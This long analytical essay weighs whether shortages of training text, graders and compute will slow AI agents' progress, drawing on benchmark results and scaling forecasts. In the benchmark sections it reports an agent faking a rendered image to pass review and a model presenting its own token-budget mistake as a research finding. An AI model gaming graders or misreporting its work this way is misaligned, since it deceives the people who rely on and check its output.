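Training may transfer between jobs because many of them require the same skills. Accountants, lawyers and engineers all have to find the right document, notice a contradiction, keep track of a long task and recover from mistakes. An agent that learned to do this in thousands of environments might need only a short introduction to a new job, much as a capable graduate does. Patel describes this as the developers' main bet, but doubts that such training will be enough. A model also doesn't have to learn efficiently in training if it can learn efficiently from the documents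 and instructions that an employer gives it. Davidson goes further and hopes for an AI that needs only a small sample of work in each new field, which assumes a better learning method.

Reed argues that models become good at whatever they train on, which leaves their abilities uneven. They could outscore law graduates on the bar exam while being nowhere near able to practise law. He says that if training on one task greatly improved performance on others, developers should have been able to demonstrate it after well over a year of intensive RL. According to Mechanize, one engineer takes about a week to build an environment, which targets a single weakness in a frontier model.

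The RL experiments by Khatri and colleagues and by Zhai and colleagues suggest that transfer between tasks is limited. Training on one set of mathematics problems improved performance on another, but training with a search tool did not affect performance in mathematics. Both results come from small models with narrow training, so they are weak evidence of what happens after training in thousands of environments.

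Prime Intellect tested a broader mixture of tasks. Its models generated tasks that required various software tools, attempted them and kept those of suitable difficulty. According to Brown, training on these tasks greatly improved scores on well-known tests of tool use. This is encouraging for automating office work, much of which consists of operating software, but the company reported its own results, and the tests resembled the training tasks.

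People who sell environments also report partial transfer. Chetan Rane of the data company Scale AI says that some generalisation happens but that it has "fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). One of Barber and Denain's interviewees found that mathematics tasks were easy to produce but transferred less well than others. Suppliers have an interest in believing that every field needs its own tasks, but buyers would have little reason to spend so much on variety if they were convinced that transfer was strong.

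The developers' purchases don't settle the question. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, and spending has spread to photography, music and design. Reed would take this as a sign that practice on one website doesn't teach a model enough about the next. But a developer who accepted Amodei's comparison with early language models, which generalised only after training on a broad sample of text, would also buy a wide range of environments.

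Progress in finished models is just as ambiguous. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built its flagship models from o1 to the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from post-training. If they are right, a developer can make large gains in many fields without new pretraining. But OpenAI was adding training tasks in many fields during those months, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from transfer and how much from direct practice.

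The importance of transfer between fields depends partly on how many training tasks developers would need without it. DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks from public code to train its V3.2 model. If each of 100 fields of office work needed 25,000 tasks of its own, the total would be 2.5 million. If four fifths of the tasks in each field taught skills that all the fields share, a developer would need those 20,000 only once, plus 5,000 for each field, or 520,000 in total.

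| | No transfer between fields | Four fifths of skills shared |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2.5 million | 520,000 |
| Price at $200 to $2,000 per task | $0.5 billion to $5 billion | $0.1 billion to $1 billion |
| Compute at $2,400 per task | $6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Expert time at 10 hours per task | 25 million hours | 5.2 million hours |

A large developer could meet the requirements in either column by 2028. Even without transfer, the tasks and compute would cost at most $11 billion, less than a quarter of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. One supplier could complete the experts' work in under two years at the rate assumed for Mercor's contractors. The number of tasks needed could be much larger, because DeepSeek's model was pretrained on vast amounts of code, and agents have no similar records of auditing or procurement to draw on. At $20,000 per task, a price Barber and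 Denain's interviewees call rare, the tasks alone would cost $50 billion.

If skills transfer poorly between tasks, automating work that a grader can check would be more expensive but probably still possible. Transfer matters much more for strategy, negotiation and other work that nobody can repeat or score, because developers can't buy the missing training tasks at any price. Agents would have to carry over judgement from checkable work, and there is little evidence that they can. Amodei has remarked that models trained on short texts can get worse when they handle longer ones. Patel takes this as a sign that practice on short tasks may not even prepare a model for long ones, though Amodei may only have been describing a technical limit. Neither pointed to an experiment in which practice on spreadsheets or code made a model better at deciding what a company should do.

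## Do agents' results show a shortage of data?

If useful training data were running short, test results should show general progress slowing and each larger pretrained model improving on the last by less than before. Results in programming should also move further ahead of results in work that no program can check, because RL would keep improving programming while progress in the other work would depend on new text. Results up to late 2026 can show whether these effects have started early, but not what will happen if the web's text runs out in 2027 or 2028.

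### Overall progress

No single test covers the last few years well, because models reach the top of most tests soon after the tests appear. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many tests. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model by finding the values that best reproduce the published scores, so it can compare models that never took the same test. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

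Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and with developers' growing use of RL. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found a linear trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024.

The record rose by 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025. It then rose by 14.9 points a year to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which scores 166 according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI revises the scores over time, and the newer figures put another recent model about a point higher than before, so the second rate may be closer to 14, which is still no sign of a slowdown.

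However, most of the tests behind the index have answers that a program can check, so it mainly measures progress in fields where RL works well. If pretraining had begun to contribute less and RL had made up the difference, the index would look much the same.

The other common measure is the time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research nonprofit, times human experts on each task and fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred tasks, all from software.

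METR's January 2026 table put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March, reached at least 16 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At that tenfold annual rate, horizons would have grown from GPT-5's 214 minutes to about 14 hours by March, so Mythos Preview was on the trend or above it.

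METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so they can't show whether progress has slowed since the spring. According to the blogger Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR also concluded in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. A single estimate doesn't show a trend, and AI research is another field with plenty of automatic tests.

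### GPT-4.5 and what came before it

People who think larger pretraining runs are no longer worthwhile often point to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Its training used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, according to outside estimates. It disappointed many users and was expensive to run, and OpenAI soon withdrew it.

GPT-4.5 set a record on the index for models that don't reason at length before answering, scoring about 8 points above the version of GPT-4o from three months earlier. But OpenAI had already released o1, which scored 5 points higher still. If Kourabi and Patel are right that o1 started from the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, RL and longer reasoning had added about 13 points without a larger pretraining run.

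OpenAI probably did not run out of text for GPT-4.5 either. Training with ten times GPT-4's compute calls for about 3.2 times GPT-4's estimated 13 trillion tokens, or 41 trillion, well below the roughly 100 trillion tokens of good text on the web. OpenAI may already have used its best sources, in which case the model would have learned less from the additional text. Outsiders can't check that, and it would mean that quality became a problem well before the text ran out.

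Earlier models also give little sign of falling returns. Among models without long reasoning, the highest score rose by only 1.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points in the eleven months to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that it rose by 6 points a year over the whole period. Better post-training probably accounts for part of the later gain. Leading developers have trained their best models to reason since GPT-4.5, so the series ends there and can't show what pretraining alone has contributed since.

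### Size, RL and longer thinking

Some pairs of models on the index differ mainly in one way, though each pair also differs in others. The gains in this table come from Epoch AI's scores, which are typically uncertain by two to four points in either direction.

| Main difference | Models | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | GPT-4o (November 2024) to GPT-4.5 | 8 |
| RL and longer reasoning | GPT-4o (November 2024) to o1 | 13 |
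| RL and longer reasoning | DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 7 |
| More computation per answer | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 3 |
| Larger model, also trained with RL | Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5 | 5 |

The DeepSeek pair is the most useful, because DeepSeek disclosed how it built R1 from V3's pretrained model. If R1's RL used about as little compute as R1-Zero's, which took less than 4% as much as pretraining, DeepSeek gained nearly as much from a small amount of RL as OpenAI did from a pretraining run ten times larger. Developers would then have had a good reason to put their money into RL even if they had unlimited text.

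The effect of longer thinking is hard to separate from that of RL, because RL teaches models to use long chains of reasoning. The Pro versions of OpenAI's models give a partial measure of it, since they use more computation on each response. The extra computation added about 2 points for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and 3 points for GPT-5.5, or two to three months of normal progress. These figures exclude what the ordinary versions gain from reasoning, which is probably more.

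In 2026, developers returned to larger models. Rough outside estimates, based on prices and hardware, put the largest at 10 to 20 trillion total parameters, compared with less than a trillion for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but doesn't specify how much each contributed.

Anthropic's releases are slightly more informative. Claude Fable 5 came out twelve days after Claude Opus 4.8 and scored almost 5 points higher, which is about four months of normal progress. Fable 5 costs more per token, which is consistent with it being a larger model. But Claude Opus 5, released six weeks later, scored 161.6 to Fable 5's 162.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Opus 5's place in Anthropic's range suggests it is the smaller of the two. If so, better training almost made up for the difference in size.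 Anthropic could also have used Fable 5 to help train Opus 5.

Epoch AI has compared models' scores with the compute used to train them to estimate how much progress came from more compute and how much from better software. This method can't isolate the effect of text, because "software" here includes anything that gets a better model from the same compute, such as cleaner data or a better RL method.

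The evidence is therefore against a collapse in the returns to size, but it provides little information about a shortage of text. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4, needs 58 trillion tokens. Developers could have trained the largest models of 2026 with that much compute without using up the web's good text, unless they used far more tokens per parameter.

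### Programming and office work

If a lack of records and graders is holding agents back, the effect should be clearest outside programming. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that agents' time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than their horizons for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at a similar rate.

Freelance work is a harder test because much of it has no answer that a program could check. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, contains 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

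At the test's launch in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or 6 of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and Fable 5 15.8%, or 38 projects. Some of the increase came from a better set-up. The newer agents had a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

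The evaluators' examples suggest that agents improved at design work as well as at projects that resemble programming. Animations became smoother and floor plans more accurate. Still, a client would have rejected all three of the Fable 5 examples that the Center for AI Safety published. In one, the model redesigned an engagement ring that looked good at first, but closer inspection showed flaws in the prongs.

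Agents' success rate on these projects was no lower when the work took professionals longer. Agents could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in a few minutes some work that takes people hours. A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for agents, so METR's figures for software can't be applied to freelance work.

The Center for AI Safety also tested whether a model could replace the human evaluators. It built an automated judge and adjusted it to accept the same share of earlier agents' projects as people did. The judge then accepted far more of the newer agents' projects than people did. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, so people must have rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. For Opus 4.8, they must have rejected at least 56%.

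An RL run that used this judge would mostly reward work that clients don't want. GPT-5.5, for example, used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its crude 3D model. To notice the fake, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, and agents are still poor at operating such programs. This is probably the clearest evidence of a data shortage in any of these results, but the shortage is of reliable grading, which more web text would do little to supply.

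### Rates of gain

AutomationBench tests agents on business workflows in office software, which are easier to check automatically than design work. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% in September 2026 (Journal du Net, *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). In November, its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 51.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). Both reports list GPT-6 Astra at 41.4%, so the scores seem comparable.

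Percentage points are a poor measure of speed when one test starts at 2% and another at 56%. Odds, the number of successes for each failure, make the comparison fairer:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

Agents' odds of success on freelance projects rose from 0.026 to 0.188 in seven to eight months. This is about a 7.3-fold increase, or about 30% a month. The table gives the same calculation for the other tests.

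| Test | Work | Easy to check automatically? | Earlier score | Later score | Growth in odds per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | Programming | Yes | 56.3% (Fable 5.1) | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) | about 30% | Hindustan Times |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | Mostly | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) | 51.4% (Fable 5.2) | about 40% | Journal du Net, Hindustan Times |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a desktop computer | Mostly | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | about 20% | OpenAI |
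| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | No | 2.5% (best at launch) | 15.8% (Fable 5) | about 30% | Center for AI Safety |

Agents improved about as fast at freelance projects as at programming, and faster at business workflows. A growing shortage of records and graders should produce the opposite. But the comparison is rough, because three of the four tests cover only two or three months and the better set-up explains some of the gain in freelance work. Developers also prefer to publish tests on which their models have improved.

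The OSWorld scores are probably not all comparable. At the test's launch in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, is very unlikely to have reached 65.7% on the same measure, so the later scores presumably give credit for partly finished tasks. The scores also don't measure speed. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

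GDPval, OpenAI's test with expert judges, covers a wider range of professions. When it launched in September 2025, the best model matched or beat a human professional in nearly half of the comparisons, a far higher rate than on freelance projects. OpenAI has since written a second version with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while writing 22% fewer tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI ran this test itself, but the gain suggests that agents are still improving at office work that is hard to grade.

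Scores are much lower when an agent has to find out for itself what matters. The AA-Briefcase benchmark has 91 tasks from multi-week projects, with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files to search. In June 2026 the best model, Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. Weaker models missed whole files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones did the obvious parts but missed details that required combining several sources.

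### Nearly right is not enough

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. But the models' work fell short on every task, and an employee who submitted it would have had to revise it. The result therefore doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the work.

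The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still made a cluttered chart, where a human designer made a simple one. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the capabilities index, and none met the employee standard.

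Some users have noticed the same weakness. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi argues that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one person's view, based partly on other users' reactions, but one would expect this behavior from heavy RL with imperfect graders.

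A model that often gets a task right can still save an employer very little time. Suppose a budget report takes four hours by hand, checking the agent's version takes one hour, and the employee redoes any bad report from scratch. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average time is

1 + 4(1 − p) hours.

At the 15.8% success rate on freelance projects, the report would take 4.4 hours with the agent, which is longer than without it. At 50% it would take 3 hours, and at 95% it would take 1.2 hours. A model could therefore improve a lot before it saved any time, and after that each improvement would directly lower costs.

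This helps explain why business results have lagged behind test scores. In July 2026, 22% of US firms in a Census Bureau survey were using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year before. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

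### What more data would fix

More training data could make agents more reliable. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test with real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard, it would get each one right about 91% of the time. An agent with that success rate can already do the work, so reinforcement learning on similar questions, with accurate graders, should help more than another trillion web pages.

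More data would help less when an agent lacks context. An agent that doesn't know which version of a sales forecast the finance director approved needs access to the company's messages, because no public text would contain the answer. Training could still teach it to search more carefully and to notice when two files disagree, which is where the best models failed on AA-Briefcase. That training would require realistic collections of company files rather than more web pages.

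It is less clear whether more data would fix poor judgement. RL could probably correct the token-limit mistake, because a grader can check whether every run returned an answer. Choosing a worthwhile experiment or a clear chart is harder to score, and Fable 5.1 made a bad chart even though it had plenty of examples of good ones. The problem may be that the model learns too little from a few examples, in which case developers would need a better learning method as well as more data.

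More training data would not shorten a company's security review or persuade a manager to reorganise a department. Epoch AI's experience suggests that some of these delays are avoidable, at least in a small organisation that knows the technology well. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it has already partly automated that step in its daily work.

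## How would a stall in scaling change the course of agent capability?

Developers need both text and compute to train better models, and growth in either could slow first. In a data stall, the supply of good text stops growing while compute keeps growing. In a compute stall, developers run short of money, chips or electricity. A compute stall would probably slow agents' progress more, because nearly every substitute for new text, from extra passes over existing text to reinforcement learning (RL), takes extra compute.

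### If only the text runs out

While compute keeps growing, a developer can train larger models on the same text, but adding parameters reduces only the loss that comes from a model's limited size. The refitted constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* imply that a model with 20 trillion parameters trained on the adjusted stock of 400 trillion tokens has about 0.011 of extra loss from its limited size and 0.010 from the limited text. The table shows how much more compute the developer would need to reach the same loss on fixed text.

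| Increase in compute with new text | Increase in compute for the same loss on fixed text |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 16 times |
| 30 times | 170 times |
| 50 times | 1,400 times |
| 100 times | out of reach at any size |

The shortage slows progress only a little at first, but the delay lengthens. If compute grows 3.55-fold a year, a gain that would take 22 months with new text takes 26 months without it, and one that would take 32 months takes about four years. With the original constants from 2022, the outlook is worse, because even an infinitely large model would bring only about as much improvement as an ordinary eightfold increase in training compute.

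Meta has already done something similar on a smaller scale by training three sizes of Llama 3 on the same text. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared the models' training compute with their time horizons. Horizons grew with compute but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They then replaced each model's compute with the amount a compute-optimal run would need to reach the same loss. This brought the results for the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models closer to a straight line. The levelling off is therefore consistent with a shortage of text, but the evidence comes from a handful of models, and the Llama measurements were less careful than METR's usual ones.

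If training data ran short, agents could still improve through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and better tools and algorithms. For example, a developer could give its agent more practice on budget reports, let it check each total in several ways and connect it to better spreadsheet software, all without new web pages. Developers could also use growing compute to run more experiments on learning methods that need less text. Agents could keep getting better for years at work whose results can be checked, while their general knowledge improved more slowly.

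### If compute stops growing

A compute stall leaves developers fewer options, because running RL attempts, rewriting text, reasoning at length and doing research experiments all use the same kinds of chips as the agents that customers pay for. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer with a fixed number of chips would have to take compute from one use to give it to another.

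Shifting compute to training could hide a stall for a while. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI expected that developers might keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their compute. There seems to be room for this, since one calculation by Whitfill and colleagues assumes that training uses only a tenth of a developer's research compute. But most of the rest goes to experiments that help researchers find better algorithms, so a developer that cut them would later make slower progress on algorithms.

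Some improvements need few extra chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter a lot when a model writes long answers. Better tools can also help. An agent that reads figures directly from an accounting system needs less computation and makes fewer mistakes than one that clicks through the menus.

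Slower growth in compute would also make the supply of training text last longer. If compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, the compute-optimal training set grows by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.2, a year. Doubling the stock of text would then delay exhaustion by about four years, compared with nine or ten months at the historical rate of compute growth. The full effects of a compute stall and a data stall are therefore unlikely to occur at the same time.

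### Which limit comes first?

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated how large a training run each input would allow by the end of the decade. It also covered latency, the unavoidable delay as each calculation waits for the one before it. The dates in the last column assume that the largest run grows 3.55-fold a year from 5×10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025.

| Input | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | Date when runs reach the low estimate |
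|---|---|---|
| Power, spread over several sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | mid-2028 |
| Text, images, audio and video | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | spring 2029 |
| Chips | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | autumn 2029 |
| Latency | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² | spring 2032 |

The study concluded that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would limit growth first, then chips. These limits are for 2030, so a developer could face a lower one sooner. The estimated limit for data has an especially wide range because nobody knew how much video and other media would help.

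Power has not stopped the largest data centres from growing so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Chips have been a tighter constraint. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the shortages in 2025 were in the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor and the advanced packaging that joins the two, not in the processors themselves.

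The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth shows some signs of slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations.

Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the industry's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Developers can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but not for long. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of all AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew 3.55-fold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would go from using a quarter of the world's AI compute to using all of it in about four years. They would have to slow down before then, since Google, Meta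 and Chinese companies also want chips.

Money could run short around the same time. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At that pace, Anthropic's spending would rise from its recent rate of nearly $40 billion a year to about $160 billion in late 2027 and $640 billion in late 2028. Much of the data center construction depends on large cloud companies. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once it does, they have to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors, who may want to see profits first.

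Those profits take longer to arrive as projects get bigger. A developer can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. It expected this to delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The estimate is uncertain, and a determined builder can move much faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

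Longer training runs have also contributed to growth. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and accounts for about a third of the progress in scaling since 2018. Runs much longer than nine months make little economic sense, because newer methods and chips overtake them. If current trends continue, developers will reach that length around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips at once, if they could get them.

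None of these limits has a precise date, but several could slow compute growth between 2027 and 2029, when text may also run out. If progress slowed in 2028, the date alone would not show that a lack of data was the cause.

### Nesov's forecast

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov uses the limit on spending to forecast when scaling will slow. He estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips in 2022, and its site in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. Computing power per dollar improves by only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth has to come from higher spending.

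He put the cost of the Abilene system at $22 billion to $28 billion and estimated that costs rise 2.35-fold a year. A system on this trend would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought investors would not pay unless AI had become far more capable. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only because chips get cheaper, at a rate of 1.4-fold a year.

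The change is larger than it may look. Training compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. To repeat that growth at the slower rate would take

ln(2,000) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 23 years,

or until about 2050. The $140 billion system could train a model with 5×10²⁸ FLOP, about the amount at which a compute-optimal run uses the whole adjusted stock of text. Developers would therefore lose fast growth in compute and fresh text within a year or two of each other.

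Readers of the post disagreed about how severe the slowdown would be. One expected chip makers to accept lower profits when demand weakened, which would make compute cheaper. Nesov replied that this could cut the cost by at most about 60%, saving less than three years out of the 23. That first reader also expected compute to keep growing by about 1.56-fold a year, based on 1.3-fold growth in production and 1.2-fold better hardware. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

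Another reader pointed out that progress lags behind compute, because developers take time to learn how to use larger systems and to exhaust the ideas they can test on them. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, he expected progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. A compute stall in the late 2020s could therefore have little effect during much of the period in which developers hope to automate office work.

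The forecast assumes that AI won't earn enough to justify larger systems. If agents replaced a substantial part of office work by 2028, investors could probably find $770 billion. The forecast therefore applies only if automation has already disappointed, and it can't by itself explain why that happened. Anthropic's compute spending has grown from $433 million in 2023 to its present rate, so investors are still willing to fund growth, though each further step is much more expensive.

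### How much would slower compute growth matter?

Whitfill and colleagues built a formal model of the link between compute and time horizons. Growth rates in it are logarithmic, so halving a growth rate of fourfold a year gives twofold a year. The model has two parts:

growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithms)

growth in algorithms = 0.95 × growth in compute for experiments

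The value of 0.454, which comes from the Llama and Qwen comparisons, means that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same. The value of 0.95 comes from an estimate for OpenAI. It means that if compute for experiments also grows tenfold, algorithms eventually become about nine times as efficient. Together, the extra training compute and better algorithms make the horizon almost eight times as long.

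In the model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. Almost half of that slowdown happens because researchers can run fewer experiments. If algorithms still improved at the same rate, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only about a quarter. In a version of the model where the number of researchers also matters and keeps rising 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth falls by about 45%.

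Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, agents reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, they reach it seven years later than on the earlier trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. The Llama and Qwen results give weak evidence that extra compute also brings diminishing returns. If it does, the one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

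These dates already look too late, because the model assumes the doubling time of about seven months that METR measured between 2019 and 2025. METR's later results imply that time horizons grew about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, the logarithmic growth rate of compute would have had to more than double, for example from fourfold a year to more than 16-fold. OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and worldwide chip sales grew more slowly than in 2023.

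Something other than total compute must have contributed to the acceleration, and RL is the obvious candidate. That casts doubt on the exact proportion in the model but not on its direction. RL is no longer a small part of training compute, so further gains from it will require more chips, and time horizons may follow compute more closely than they did in the past two years.

### A worked example

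A simple calculation shows how much the timing of a stall matters. Suppose the 50% time horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, the lowest value consistent with METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, and doubles every four months. The time until it reaches 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, is

4 × log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 28 months,

which gives September 2028. The table compares this with two cases in which the doubling time rises to 12 months.

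| Doubling time | 167 hours (a working month) | 2,000 hours (a working year) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months throughout | mid-2027 | September 2028 |
| 12 months from January 2028 | mid-2027 | end of 2029 |
| 12 months from January 2027 | spring 2028 | end of 2031 |

By January 2028, the horizon would be 512 hours, two doublings short of a working year. A stall that began then would delay the working-year horizon by 15 months. If the stall began a year earlier, the horizon would be 64 hours, with almost five doublings to go, and the delay would be more than three years. A stall that began in January 2028 would have to raise the doubling time to 24 months to cause an equally long delay. A stall that began in 2029 would come too late to delay this milestone.

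A 12-month doubling time would be a severe slowdown. Under the proportional rule from Whitfill and colleagues, it corresponds to compute growth falling from 3.55-fold to about 1.5-fold a year. Nesov's figure of 1.4-fold gives a doubling time of about 15 months. Both doubling times are probably too pessimistic for a data stall, which leaves compute growing.

The trend may not extend this far. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and a year of work requires skills that short tasks seldom test, such as changing plans when a project's goals change. A long horizon also wouldn't mean that knowledge work can be automated, because these horizons are for software tasks at a 50% success rate.

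### Could automated research overcome a shortage?

If AI systems take over AI research, they might find a way to learn from much less data, in which case a data stall would be short. This is part of the reasoning behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. In the sequence that optimists expect, as Transformer describes it, AI first becomes good enough at programming and research to improve itself. Within a few months, it generates its own training data and develops a learning method as efficient as a person's. Less than a year after automating its own improvement, it can transform the rest of the economy.

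Davidson thinks the research stage is the easiest place to start, because programs can check code and the experts already work for the company. He expects better learning methods to follow quickly and gives driving as an example. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. An AI that could quickly learn law, a video game and drug discovery would probably have found a general way of learning.

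Davidson also expects money to help. Developers already buy data, and they also use compute to generate it, by some guesses around 20% of their total compute. He argues that "the market economy will find a way" if people will pay enough for the missing data.

Reed replies that money can't quickly buy experience that nobody has recorded or gained yet. Besides writing code, researchers have to choose worthwhile experiments, coordinate dozens of projects and keep enormous computing clusters running. Even a more efficient learner can't learn from an experiment that nobody has run. Reed expects the delays to lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

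He also doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing a new learning method, and says that "coming up with new paradigms is probably precisely the kind of thing" that would be hardest for them. This doubt challenges Davidson's plan, which depends on such an invention.

The disagreement depends partly on how long experiments take. An automated researcher can train thousands of small models in a week and learn from the results, which favours Davidson. A frontier training run can take most of a year, so even a researcher that learned everything it could from each run would have very few to learn from. This hardly matters if small experiments predict the results of large ones, but the studies of repeated text suggest that they might often mislead, which would make Reed's delays more plausible.

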